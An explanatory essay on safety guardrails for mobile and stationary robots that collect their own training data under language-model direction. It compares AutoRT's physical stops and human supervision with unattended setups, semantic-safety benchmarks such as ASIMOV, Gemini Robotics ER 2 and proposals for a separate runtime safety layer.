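# Safety guardrails for robots that collect their own training data under language-model direction

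## How a language model directs a robot that gathers its own training data

Robots that learn need records of what robots' cameras recorded, how their motors moved and whether each attempt succeeded. People make most of these records by steering robots by hand, but a few laboratories have had robots collect their own. A mobile manipulator (a robot arm on a driving base) moves through a room whose contents nobody has listed for it. A large language model (LLM), which reads and writes text, proposes a task there, the robot tries it, and the attempt becomes training data. The best-documented system of this kind is AutoRT, which Google DeepMind ran in four office buildings and published in January 2024.

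Nobody writes out the robot's tasks beforehand, so the safety of bystanders and property depends on guardrails, meaning any controls that limit what the robot can do or attempt, whatever its software decides. AutoRT's guardrails were mostly old and simple, such as a stop button and a person watching. Researchers disagree about whether such controls are enough, and the disagreement is hard to judge without knowing what the robot does while collecting data.

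### Why robot data is scarce

Language models had the internet to learn from. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) puts the training sets of the biggest AI models at tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Robots have no comparable supply of data, because a useful record has to pair what the robot saw with the commands its motors received, and ordinary video doesn't include those commands. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) finds that even first-person video with captions teaches a model about scenes and the order of events but does not directly supervise a robot's actions.

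In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training material for a current vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text and answers in text. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of data. At that rate, he wrote, general-purpose robots are 100,000 years off. This is more a provocation than a forecast, since it assumes a fixed rate of collection and the rate has already risen. 彭 (2026), in *机器人低质数据泛滥*, a Chinese business report on the flood of poor robot data, mentions one firm with over 200,000 hours of recordings from real robots, or roughly 23 years. The largest openly available dataset is much smaller, at 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think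 of to get more data*.

People usually make such data by teleoperation, steering the robot directly through each episode (one recorded attempt at one task). Goldberg likens it to puppeteering. It works, but *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes it as costly and hard to scale. Even with 18 research institutions contributing, DROID, a well-known dataset that people collected by hand, contains only 350 hours of data across 76,000 recorded trajectories, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025).

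Simulation is cheaper, but Goldberg writes that it works well for walking and flying and badly for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop a glass. He prefers to put robots to work and keep the data they record. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, accumulated 22 years of data in four years of sorting parcels. In *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels*, Grannen, Pan and colleagues (2025) did something similar on a small scale, placing a mobile manipulator in a library for two weeks. The robot photographed 2,103 shelves and saved the librarians an estimated 18.7 hours, and its images raised a vision-language model's accuracy at identifying the books from 32% to 71.8%.

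A robot has to be good enough to employ before it can learn on the job. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics startup Skild, described this to Understanding AI as a "chicken-and-egg problem." AutoRT avoids it by not requiring the robot to be useful, only to try things in as many different places as possible. The variety of places may matter a lot. *AIRoA-0* (2026) cites a finding that a policy's ability to cope with new environments and objects follows a power law in the number of environments and objects in its training data.

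Physical robots may not remain the main source of training data. 彭 quotes Zhang Heng, the founder of a simulation company, who predicts that their share will keep falling as simulators improve and as people record themselves with head cameras and sensor gloves. Zhang sells simulation, so his prediction deserves some skepticism, but it has some support. *AIRoA-0* reviews one system whose developers pre-trained it on recordings from wearable devices, without any robot data. They still used a small amount of robot data to adapt it to each task, and Zhang's own method also starts from some real recordings. The share of data from physical robots may well shrink, but the need for robots that act in real rooms seems unlikely to disappear soon.

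### One cycle of AutoRT

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that work in buildings where people also walk around, with fewer supervisors than robots. The software assumes nothing about the layout of the building or the things in it. Each robot has a mobile base, an arm with seven joints, and a camera on its head. Before it starts, it receives a bounding box, the region in which it must stay for safety. It receives no object locations, so it has to find an object before it can pick it up.

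**Driving to a spot.** The robots map each site once, and every robot there then loads a copy. The map stores each detected object as an embedding (a list of numbers that encodes meaning) together with a position. To choose where to go, the software compares each entry φ_i with φ_q, the average embedding of a fixed list of object names:

score_i = (φ_i·φ_q − min) / (max − min)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest values of φ_i·φ_q on the map, so the least promising spot scores 0 and the most promising scores 1. The robot picks a spot with probability proportional to score_i^β. The team used β = 1, so a spot scoring 0.8 is twice as likely to be picked as one scoring 0.4. With β = 3 it would be eight times as likely, and the robots would see far less variety.

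To steer the robots towards easier tasks, the team used a list of about seventy names from earlier projects. The list includes apple, sponge, paper cup, fridge and socket. It also includes human, which is a little odd. One word in seventy barely shifts an average, so including it hardly means that the robots went looking for people, but nobody revised the list during the project.

**Describing the scene.** Once the robot has arrived, a VLM uses the camera image to describe the scene and name five objects in it, for instance soap, napkin, snack, cloth and sponge. The LLM receives only this text, so its input omits any object the VLM misses and includes any the VLM hallucinates. Ahn and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with motion blur.

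**Proposing tasks.** The software first picks one of three collection methods at random, with odds that depend mainly on how many robots each person is supervising. It then sends the LLM a prompt containing a role ("I'm a robot operating in an office"), a list of rules called a robot constitution, the description of the scene, and a request suited to the chosen method. For teleoperation, the LLM must propose ten tasks, none of them "boring pick and place", and the prompt gives putting a key into a lock as an example. For the learned policy, the LLM must keep to a few sentence patterns, such as those for picking something up, knocking it over, or opening and closing it. For the scripted policy, it may only propose things to pick up.

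An LLM is useful here because it contains rough knowledge of what objects are for. As a baseline, Ahn and colleagues paired verbs from a fixed list with objects the VLM had named, producing instructions like "open keyboard". In five test scenes, 52% of these tasks were feasible, compared with 83% of the tasks the LLM proposed. A person can also steer the LLM. Adding guidance such as "collect gardening tasks" to the prompt raised the share of relevant tasks from 28% to 61%, though the share of feasible tasks fell to 77%.

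**Filtering them.** A second LLM call, which the authors call affordance filtering and which amounts to a task filter, goes through the proposals. Its prompt repeats the constitution and summarises what each collection method can do. For every task the LLM must name a suitable method or give a reason for rejection. The worked examples in the prompt give the flavour:

- "Pick up tea bag" goes to the scripted policy.
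- "Peel the banana" fails because it takes two arms.
- "Pick person" fails because a robot may not harm anyone.
- "Pick up a shadow" fails because a shadow is not an object.

In the paper's own check, this step raised the share of acceptable tasks from 88% to 93%. The software then picks one of the remaining tasks at random.

**Attempting one.** What happens next depends on the robot policy, the program that turns observations into movements. AutoRT could use two such programs or a person:

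- *Scripted pick.* The program looks up the object's position, lowers the gripper towards it, starts to close at 5 centimetres, closes fully at 2, and lifts by 25. An LLM wrote the first draft and engineers repaired the edge cases. Nothing in the published pseudocode checks for a person or an obstacle in the way, so any such check has to come from outside the policy.
- *Teleoperation.* A person takes over and performs the task with the robot's arm.
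- *RT-2.* This is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned policy that takes images and an instruction and outputs movements. Google DeepMind published it in 2023.

The system stores the episode and scores how novel it is. The visual part of the score is the distance from an image model's embedding of the episode to the nearest of 1,000 clusters of earlier data. The robot then resets and the cycle starts again, occasionally after a person tidies up.

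The main goal was novelty, so the team gathered over a hundred toys, cans and other items, scattered some of them around the sites and swapped them daily. In a pilot study, the robots read their diversity scores aloud, and the supervisors rearranged the rooms to raise the scores, leaving crooked tables, overturned recycling bins and objects piled on chairs. Rewarding unfamiliar scenes gives people a reason to create them, which can conflict with guardrails that include keeping the room in order.

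### What seven months produced

Ahn and colleagues ran AutoRT for about seven months on 53 robots, with more than 20 operating at once at the peak. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024), gives the total as 52. The fleet recorded about 77,000 episodes covering more than 6,650 different instructions.

| Collection method | Episodes | Share of all episodes | Success rate |
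|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted pick | 73,293 | 95% | 21% |
| Teleoperation | 3,060 | 4% | 82% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 1% | 4.7% |

AutoRT collected about as many episodes as DROID, but their contents are very different. Nearly all of AutoRT's episodes show a simple script trying to pick something up, and across all three methods fewer than one attempt in four succeeded. RT-2 did so badly that the team used it less. They attributed its poor performance to rooms, objects and driving that differed greatly from its training data. These success rates don't measure safety. For example, a robot can fail harmlessly by closing its gripper on empty air, or knock over a cup while completing its task.

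There is limited evidence that AutoRT's data helped a little. The team trained RT-1, an older policy, on an equal mix of its original data and AutoRT's. Its successes rose from 0 to 3 in 24 attempts at picking things up from different heights, and from 1 to 3 in 10 attempts at wiping. When the team used only the teleoperated episodes, the picking gain vanished. This hints that the scripted data contributed something, but there were too few attempts to be sure. On the project's website, also titled *AutoRT*, Ahn and colleagues call the system a "research proof-of-concept".

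These are also early results, and robot policies have improved considerably since. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a VLM choose practice tasks for a newer VLA based on what the scene allowed and what the policy still did badly. Success over eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. One six-hour run yielded 456 episodes, with 30 human interventions to correct the scene. In *EXIMO* (2026), a VLM breaks hard tasks into steps that a VLA can manage, and the VLA then trains on the attempts. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to AutoRT's division of labour. A VLM proposed tasks and a VLA attempted them, unsupervised, for up to eight hours at a stretch. Limits on the joints and the workspace were used in place of a human supervisor. Such limits are a simple form of runtime safety layer, which is a component outside the policy and the language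 model that checks plans or movements and can block them.

These results are not directly comparable with those from 2024. Yin and colleagues used an arm fixed to a table, and Fang and colleagues wrote their task list in advance and stayed in one workspace, whereas AutoRT's robots had to drive around and find tasks. *Look Before You Move* (2026) reports 38% end-to-end success for an agent trained in simulation and tested on a real mobile robot that had to locate an object and get to it first. So although RT-2's 4.7% is a poor guide to what robots can do now, 71.9% is also a poor guide to how a robot would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen.

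### The guardrails

In an appendix, Ahn and colleagues list the controls that they put in place for operational safety:

- **Force-triggered pause.** Every robot stops moving if the force detected on its joints passes a set threshold.
- **Emergency stop (e-stop).** Every robot has a physical button with which a person can disengage it at once.
- **Line-of-sight supervision.** At least one person supervises from a place where all the robots are in view. The exception is a barricaded workspace, an area closed off so that people cannot come within a robot's reach.
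- **Removal of unsafe objects.** During regular operation, staff take away things that a robot could not handle safely. The prompt also tells the LLM to leave such things alone.
- **A human check before demonstrations.** Before each teleoperated episode, the person who is about to steer the robot looks over the task that the LLM has generated.

The paper also describes another control, the driving boundary. The researchers changed only this boundary from site to site, so they could start collecting data in a new building within a day.

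Google DeepMind included physical controls because, as it wrote in the announcement, even a well-prompted model that criticises its own output cannot guarantee safety. It described the force stop, the human supervisor and the deactivation switch as layers taken from classical robotics. Engineers would class the force stop and the switch as safety functions, which are controls whose failure would raise the risk of injury and whose reliability is therefore rated.

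Ahn and colleagues end the appendix by writing that many of these controls "are standard practice in robot learning". They expect people to demand more of robots as robot policies and LLMs improve, and they anticipate that protocols for verification (the evidence that a guardrail does what it is specified to do at a stated reliability) will become "more complex and important to get right". They do not say what those protocols would contain.

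## The case for simple physical limits, with or without a person watching

Ahn and colleagues added physical controls because prompted models come with "no guarantees on safety". They say little more, but this reason supports a fairly strong argument for physical limits.

Nothing forces an LLM's output to comply with the robot constitution, and the task filter is only a second LLM call with the same rules. If the VLM's description leaves out a knife, the first call may propose a task that involves the knife's drawer, and the second may approve it because it has no better information. In the paper's own check, the filter let through 14 of the 31 tasks it should have rejected (45%).

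A joint that halts above a certain force fails for different reasons than the filter does, such as a faulty sensor or a badly chosen threshold. If it failed in 10% of the cases where it is needed (a made-up figure for illustration), and did so independently of the filter, only 4.5% of the bad tasks would get past both. A force limit wouldn't stop a robot from gently pouring water over a laptop. Still, a control that doesn't depend on a model's account of the scene should add more than another control that does. It also keeps working when the model changes. AutoRT compares two VLMs for describing scenes, and swapping one for the other changes the proposed tasks but doesn't affect the stop button.

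The person on site is there to catch hazards that a force sensor can't recognise. All 14 tasks that the filter missed were meant for teleoperation, where the prompt pushed the LLM towards unusual tasks, and the human operators rejected them. Ahn and colleagues take this as evidence that human supervision is important. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion, though it calls all 31 proposals unsafe when some were only infeasible.

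This evidence shows that people will refuse a bad task when they are about to perform it themselves by teleoperation, which made up only 4% of AutoRT's episodes. It doesn't establish that someone watching four robots will notice when one of them starts a bad task.

### Where the standard practice comes from

Ahn and colleagues cite no source for their remark that many of these controls are standard practice, but the history mostly supports it. A good early example is *Autonomously Learning to Visually Detect Where Manipulation Will Succeed* (Nguyen and Kemp, 2012), in which a PR2, a two-armed mobile manipulator, taught itself to work switches and drawers. It practiced mostly in the Aware Home, a house at the Georgia Institute of Technology for testing new technology.

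A user first drove the robot up to a device, marked a starting point with a green laser pointer and chose two behaviours that undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer. The robot then practised by itself. It drove back and forth between the device and eight positions in the room, tried the behaviour at different points and recorded which worked. After each attempt it retrained a classifier that predicts success from the camera image, then tried the point where the prediction was least certain. Because each success set up the opposite behaviour, nobody had to reset the scene. The paper's counts add up to 1,045 attempts on six devices. In 110 later test trials, the robot never needed more than two tries.

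This is essentially AutoRT's loop without the language model. Nguyen and Kemp warn that "an unrestrained learning system" can endanger itself, its surroundings or people. They limited their robot to a few classes of behaviour and let it practise only in parts of the home that users had designated as safe. Its arm was also compliant, so it gave way when something pushed back, and it used touch sensing to determine when to stop. To flip a light switch, the robot reached forward until pressure sensors in its fingertips registered contact, then slid the finger along the plate until an accelerometer in the gripper detected the jolt of the switch.

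The robot needed touch sensing as much for the task as for safety. Each time it drove up to a device, it stopped about 2 centimetres off (one standard deviation), and a light switch is only 0.8 centimetres wide. Replaying a recorded movement would usually have missed, so the robot had to feel for the surface. Such controls may spread partly because they are useful even when nobody is at risk. This dual use also means that the paper's results measure success at flipping switches, not how often touch sensing prevented damage.

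Nguyen and Kemp don't list a supervisor among their safety measures. The training ran without intervention, except that an experimenter paused and resumed it when the batteries ran low. But people had already chosen the room, the device and the behaviours, and that choice probably accounted for much of the safety. AutoRT kept the stops and the boundaries but, in principle, dropped the short list of behaviours. In practice, 95% of its episodes came from one script for picking things up, so the robots did a narrower range of things than the LLM's proposals might suggest.

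From 2012 until AutoRT, much of the self-collected data came from arms that stayed in one place. Ahn and colleagues cite grasping projects from 2015 to 2018 as examples of work in constrained laboratory environments. One of them, by Pinto and Gupta, involved 50,000 tries over 700 robot-hours, according to its title as listed by Yin and colleagues. In another, QT-Opt, seven arms made over 580,000 grasp attempts in roughly 800 robot-hours, according to *Physical AI*. Each arm therefore made an attempt about every five seconds, which is too fast for a person to approve each grasp. Any safety in such a project must come from how people set up the arm and its surroundings beforehand.

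Robots also returned to collecting data in ordinary buildings. Ahn and colleagues compare their varied settings to those of a 2018 project by Gupta and colleagues, which gathered data in homes. Ahn's team believes AutoRT was the first system in which LLM-controlled robots drove around real places, proposed their own goals and acted on them.

Written laboratory rules show similar habits. The University of Illinois requires a hazard assessment and a committee's approval before anyone experiments with a robot arm. Its rules for running one include these:

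- E-stops must work and be within reach whenever the robot has power.
- Anyone running new code must watch the robot with a hand on the button.
- A "safety-buddy" must be present while the robot does anything autonomously.
- Tape, barriers or signs must mark off the workspace of any robot that poses a significant risk of injury.
- Everyone must stay outside that workspace during autonomous operation, unless the robot is of a collaborative type, designed to work near people.

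One university's rules can't establish what every laboratory does. They do suggest that AutoRT's supervision was on the loose side. Each person watched three to five mobile robots at once, or up to eight stationary ones, and having a robot in view is different from having its button within reach. Ahn and colleagues don't say where the supervisors stood or how far they were from the buttons. (Whether a person can react in time even with a hand on the button is a separate problem.)

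"Standard practice" seems a fair description of the individual controls, but it only means that laboratories commonly use them. Laboratories adopted them for robots doing a few known tasks in front of the people who programmed them, so they could be inadequate for a robot whose next task nobody has chosen.

### Leaving the robot alone overnight

Some researchers rely on physical limits without a human supervisor. If the robot can't leave a small, known area, they can let it run by itself. Running it in an empty room saves the cost of a supervisor and avoids the risk of injuring one, since the supervisor is the person most likely to be standing near the arm when something goes wrong.

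PlayWorld, which Yin and colleagues built at Princeton, is the clearest example. It trains a world model, here a video model that predicts what the cameras will show if the robot makes a given movement. The model has to learn about slips, collisions and missed grasps. Human demonstrations contain few of these because people mostly succeed, so a somewhat clumsy robot is an advantage.

The arm stands at a table with a square of tape on it. At the start of each episode, a VLM receives the camera images and a prompt. The prompt describes the VLM as a robot trying to rearrange the objects in the square at random, and instructs it to ignore anything that isn't on the table. If an object is outside the square, the VLM must output an instruction to move that object towards the centre. Otherwise it makes up a short task, such as putting the carrot in the bowl. A VLA called π0.5-DROID then attempts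 to carry out the VLM's instruction.

Yin and colleagues also have the VLM vary its wording to get more varied data, because small changes in an instruction can make the VLA behave quite differently. For instance, a request to "flip the block upside-down" falls outside what the VLA was trained on. Safety therefore can't depend on the policy behaving predictably, since the method is partly meant to produce unpredictable behaviour.

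Safety depends instead on a "lightweight safety filter". It limits each joint to prevent drastic movements and keeps the arm within a conservative workspace, whatever the VLM proposes and whatever the VLA outputs. The filter also includes the retrieval of objects that drift towards the edge of the arm's reach, which does depend on the VLM noticing the drift. But if the VLM misses a carrot rolling off the table, the likely result is a night of useless data rather than a safety problem.

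With this arrangement, the eight-hour runs could continue overnight, and the system collected 30 hours of data for the main experiments. People otherwise only checked on the robot occasionally and reset the scene. The objects were a bowl, a carrot, a toy polar bear, two blocks and a towel, so there was little to break even when a task failed badly. Practising inside the resulting world model then improved a policy's success on the real robot by up to 65%. This practice has some safety benefit too, because the policy makes its mistakes in generated video instead of on the real robot.

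Yin and colleagues mention two systems related to PlayWorld. In SOAR (2024), a VLM also proposes the tasks, and in Tether (2026), VLMs guide a robot's autonomous play. The most ambitious unattended system may be the one in *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Each of its eight stationary two-armed robots had its own coding agent, an LLM that writes and runs software. The agents rewrote the robots' training code, tested the results on the hardware and copied good ideas from one another. On a task of inserting pins into holes, going from one robot to eight cut the time needed to reach near-perfect success from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Xiao and colleagues want people out of this loop because they say "babysitting" robots limits how fast the robots improve.

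The safeguard is a hard limit on the arms' positions and movements. Any breach counts as a failed attempt and triggers an automatic reset. The coding agents help write the code for these limits during an initial phase, and people review it. The code is then frozen, so the agents can use it but can't change it. The limit is therefore independent of the agents only after the freeze, and its reliability depends on how well people reviewed the code.

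One of the tasks was to pick up scissors and cut a zip tie. AutoRT's constitution forbids sharp objects. Scissors are much less dangerous at a stationary workstation with nobody in reach, so confining the robot can allow tasks that would be reckless in a shared kitchen.

*AutoEval* (2025) describes a system that tests robot policies for long periods rather than collecting training data, but it faces the same problem. Its arms can't move beyond set coordinates, and a cap on each joint's effort keeps them from pressing too hard under a bad policy. The researchers also taped the drawer and the cloth to the table and covered a toy sink with plastic wrap so that the gripper wouldn't jam in it. Most of these measures protect the equipment. When a joint reports an error, software reboots it at a safe position.

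If a supervised robot stops, someone can find out why before it moves again. An unattended robot would lose the rest of the night waiting for a person, so its designers have it reset automatically and carry on, and it may then repeat the same mistake until morning. Repeating a mistake doesn't matter much when the robot is moving a carrot or a towel, but it would if a motor were slowly overheating.

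Other groups working with stationary robots still rely on a person. In *Recova* (2026), the robot first tries to recover from its own failures, and an operator steps in when no learned skill works, so one operator can look after several stations. In *F4R* (2026), the robot ends an attempt when it detects a collision, loses communication or runs out of time. A person remains available for the emergency stop but doesn't diagnose failures or demonstrate anything. F4R's robot works at a tabletop, much as PlayWorld's does, so even in the easiest case there is no agreement that a robot can run unattended.

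### How far the unattended record reaches

Yin and colleagues write that their design "works well in practice". It may well do so, but 30 hours is a short time to learn about rare accidents. If dangerous events occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in 30 hours is e^(−30λ), which stays above 5% for any λ up to about 0.1. Even 30 hours without a dangerous event would therefore be compatible with one every ten hours, or almost one per eight-hour night. Nobody believes the true rate for a slow arm and a toy bear is near that high, but that confidence comes from what we know about the arm and the table, and the running time adds very little to it.

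When an arm is fixed at a known table, engineers can define a region in which they know everything the arm could hit. Joint limits on a mobile manipulator can't give them that knowledge, because the region the arm can reach moves with the robot. The arm can be within its limits whether it is over an empty floor or next to a glass door or somebody's head.

In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent learned household tasks on a wheeled, two-armed robot by trying things out and turning what worked into programs. Before the robot moved, the software checked each command against the workspace bounds, the joint limits, the load on the joints and possible collisions between parts of the robot's own body, and refused any command that failed. The robot still hit a cabinet. A preview of planned movements was available, but it used a model of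 the robot without the room around it. After the collision, the agent wrote a check for clear space before each turn of the base. That is impressive, but learning from a collision would be unsafe if the robot could hit a person.

The roles that people play in these systems vary with the robot's freedom of movement, though not neatly:

| System | Robot | What people do during autonomous runs |
|---|---|---|
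| Nguyen and Kemp | Mobile, in designated areas | Pause the robot when its batteries run low |
| Ahn and colleagues | Mobile, in shared buildings | One person watches three to five robots |
| Ahn and colleagues | Stationary | One person watches up to eight robots |
| *F4R* | Tabletop | One person stays available for the e-stop |
| Yin and colleagues | Stationary arm | Check occasionally, with nobody there overnight |
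| Xiao and colleagues | Stationary, two arms | Do not intervene once the set-up is complete |
| Huang and colleagues | Mobile, household tasks | Arm the robot before it can move, and reset the scene |

Of the mobile robots covered here, only the one from 2012 had neither a watcher nor an operator's switch among its stated safeguards, and it could do little except press switches and pull drawers. PlayWorld's record is decent evidence for leaving a confined arm alone with soft objects, but almost no evidence for leaving a robot alone in an office. Yin and colleagues call moving beyond a controlled laboratory an open challenge, although the difficulties they list concern learning from more varied data rather than safety.

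Removing the supervisor may also save less than "fully autonomous" suggests if people still have to keep returning to reset the workspace. A second survey, *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026), cites a study of large-scale autonomous collection in which resetting objects and keeping conditions stable still took substantial work. For some tasks, a few human demonstrations helped more than many autonomous episodes.

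### The barricade exemption

The two views are closer than they first appear, because AutoRT's rules don't require a supervisor when the workspace is barricaded. Ahn and colleagues don't explain the exception, but presumably the supervisor is there mainly to protect other people, and isn't needed if they can't get in. Similarly, they let one person watch more robots when the robots were stationary, because those had a smaller range of motion.

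The remaining disagreement is about what counts as confinement. PlayWorld's limits restrict where the arm can move but don't keep people out of that space, as a barricade would. The two give the same protection only if nobody approaches the table. A cleaner who leans across it at night is inside the arm's permitted workspace, and the VLM has instructions to ignore anything that isn't on the table. Yin and colleagues' safeguards cover the arm and the objects, not access to the room. For a stationary arm, a fence or a locked door closes this gap cheaply, and a laboratory that adds one can probably satisfy both views. It would still break the rules at the University of Illinois, which make no exception for closed-off areas.

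With mobile robots, a team has to give up more to qualify for the exemption. AutoRT's driving boundary doesn't stop people from walking in, so it doesn't count as a barricade. A team could instead close a kitchen after hours and run the robots there. They would lose the scenes with people, which the robots were instructed to avoid anyway, but keep most of the variety in objects and furniture that AutoRT was meant to capture. This seems like a sensible compromise for much data collection.

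Locking a robot alone in a kitchen protects passers-by but not the kitchen itself, since the robot can still leave a tap running until somebody unlocks the door. AutoRT's supervisors also tidied up after the robots and turned down the bad tasks that reached them for teleoperation, which a locked door can't do.

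## The case for judgement in the model and for a separate safety layer

A robot alone in a locked kitchen could start a fire by putting a soft toy on a hot stove. It could do this without breaking any of the physical limits described so far, because it would not need to press hard on anything, leave its permitted area or come near a person.

Google DeepMind's robotics team concludes from such cases that the model directing the robot has to recognise danger itself. Another group of researchers agrees that force limits don't prevent the stove hazard, but doubts that anyone should trust the model to act on what it recognises. This group wants a runtime safety layer that can refuse actions.

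### Teaching the model what is dangerous

The argument for judgement in the model starts with the fact that hazards depend on context. Putting a cloth toy on a stove is harmless if the stove is cold but could start a fire if it is hot, and the forces on the robot's joints are the same in both cases. An engineer could add a rule about stoves, but would then need rules about toasters, radiators and candles, and a robot that finds its own tasks will eventually encounter a hazard that nobody listed. A model trained on internet text and images already contains rough knowledge that cloth burns. Google DeepMind calls the use of such knowledge semantic safety.

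In 2025 its researchers published two sets of tests for it, both called ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set. For one part of that set, people took photographs and wrote a context and an instruction for each. The model has to judge whether the instruction is undesirable, and the scorer compares its answer with a stored true-or-false answer. The designers made sure the answer depends on the photograph, so a model can't pass by spotting alarming words. For example, "Put the cup down there" might be fine in one photograph and dangerous in another.

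Another part of the benchmark uses real images from an existing robotics dataset. Sermanet and colleagues altered the images to contain something undesirable and paired them with generated instructions, some of them acceptable. A model that refuses everything therefore scores badly, which is important because a robot that refuses everything collects no data. The best result on the benchmark was 84.3% agreement with the reference answers, which leaves about one verdict in six wrong. The model achieved this with a robot constitution that software had generated from data, which did better than the constitutions people had written.

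The second set, ASIMOV-2.0, draws on accounts of real injuries and on the operating limits of robots. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, used generative models to turn these into realistic images and videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. They wanted to know whether models grasp, for instance, that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand hot coffee to a child. The benchmark has three parts:

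- ASIMOV-Injury tests whether a model understands how likely and how severe an injury is, given a description, an image or a video.
- ASIMOV-Constraints tests whether it obeys instructions about a particular robot body, such as limits on force or reach.
- ASIMOV-Video tests whether it notices a risk as it develops.

According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, no major model tested kept its rate of constraint violations below 30%, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The test is hard because the model has to combine the robot's limits, some physics and what it sees. But people should not leave a robot unattended if it ignores its own limits in three cases out of ten. Jindal and colleagues also trained models to reason explicitly about the limits in their instructions, and those models scored best on constraints.

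In a demonstration in Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a model watches a video of a child near an electrical outlet. It identifies electric shock as the risk and puts the last moment at which somebody could intervene at 3.5 seconds into the video. This is useful information that no sensor on a robot's joints could provide. The demonstration does not show what a robot should do with the information or whether it could act in time.

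### Gemini Robotics ER 2

The most recent work of this kind is Gemini Robotics ER 2, a VLM that Google DeepMind released on 30 July 2026. It plans a task and hands the movements to a separate VLA. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear.

AutoRT's LLM received a text description before each attempt and nothing afterwards, so it could not react if someone walked in. ER 2 receives video while the robot works, and developers can give it a stop command as one of its tools. It can also tell a person from a chair without the robot touching either, whereas a force sensor needs contact.

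The announcement doesn't say how many times the team ran the halting test, how fast the robot was moving or how close the person came. It does include a chart of benchmark results. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a post on a software vendor's blog, gives these figures as Google DeepMind's own:

| Model | Followed safety instructions | Human proximity, 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
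| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

If these figures are right, models have improved a lot at this since 2025, when ASIMOV-2.0 found violation rates above 30%. The tests may differ, so the figures can't be used to calculate a rate of progress. ER 1.6, Google DeepMind's robotics model, was released only in April 2026, yet it did far worse than two general-purpose models. For about four months, the newest robotics model was therefore not the safest choice.

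A score of 93.0% is impressive for a model but low for a control that protects people. As a rough illustration, suppose the model had a 93% chance of judging correctly each time someone approached, independently of other approaches. If people approached the robot twenty times a day, it would make at least one mistake on about 77% of days (1 − 0.93^20). This probably overstates the danger, because some of the mistakes would be needless stops and a model that watches continuously has more than one chance to detect a person.

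However, the model gets few chances to catch a problem, because the public streaming service accepts at most one image per second, according to Utomo. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second could be 2 metres away in one image and 0.6 metres away in the next, and the model would still need time to respond. Hansen and Xu write that ER 2 runs four times as fast as much larger models and has the sub-second latency that safe operation requires, but they don't give a latency figure. They report that it locates events in video with an average error of 0.96 seconds. Individual errors could be much larger, and the figure doesn't measure how quickly the model reacts.

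Alongside the model, Google DeepMind introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model directing a robot instead of answering questions about pictures. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities it covers: refusing tasks that break operating limits, triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close, keeping the VLA from attempting tasks that are infeasible or too unlike its training data, and asking a human for help when an instruction or a scene is ambiguous. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes the refusals as applying to individual tool calls, so the model can refuse partway through a task.

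These abilities suit a robot that collects its own data. A planner that could predict when a task was too unfamiliar would have prevented many useless attempts by AutoRT's RT-2 policy. It is unclear how well ER 2 does, because the announcements give no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic and refer readers to a separate safety technical report.

Google DeepMind does not claim that good judgement in the model is enough. Its safety page describes semantic, physical and operational safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. On the same page, which is about the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, the company writes that the feature that stops the robot for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends connecting the VLA both to a reasoning model for semantic safety and to hardware-specific, safety-critical low-level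 controllers that prevent collisions and regulate force.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) sets still stricter restrictions, forbidding users to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including in places where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. A mobile robot that chooses its own tasks in a shared office arguably fits that description. The company's position seems to be that the model's judgement should reduce how often the other safeguards have to act, but that nobody should rely on it if those safeguards fail to act.

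### Why put enforcement outside the model?

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument for a separate layer in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. (Foundation models are large, broadly trained models, including LLMs, VLMs and VLAs.) Their position paper proposes an architecture and defends it with worked examples, but they did not build or test it.

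They start by dividing safety into three kinds:

- **Action safety** means that the robot's movements stay within physical limits. It doesn't hit things, exceed its joint limits or push too hard.
- **Decision safety** means that what the robot is doing makes sense in context. The toy on the stove fails here, and so does pouring coffee too fast.
- **Human-centred safety** means that people find the robot predictable and understandable, and that it respects their intentions and social norms.

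Most of the guardrails in AutoRT belong to the first kind. A force-triggered pause, for example, works the same way whether or not the task was sensible. Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot handing over a knife. A physical filter can't recognise the danger, and a model that does recognise it reacts too slowly to prevent a collision. They conclude that a robot needs several specialised mechanisms, because no single one does both jobs.

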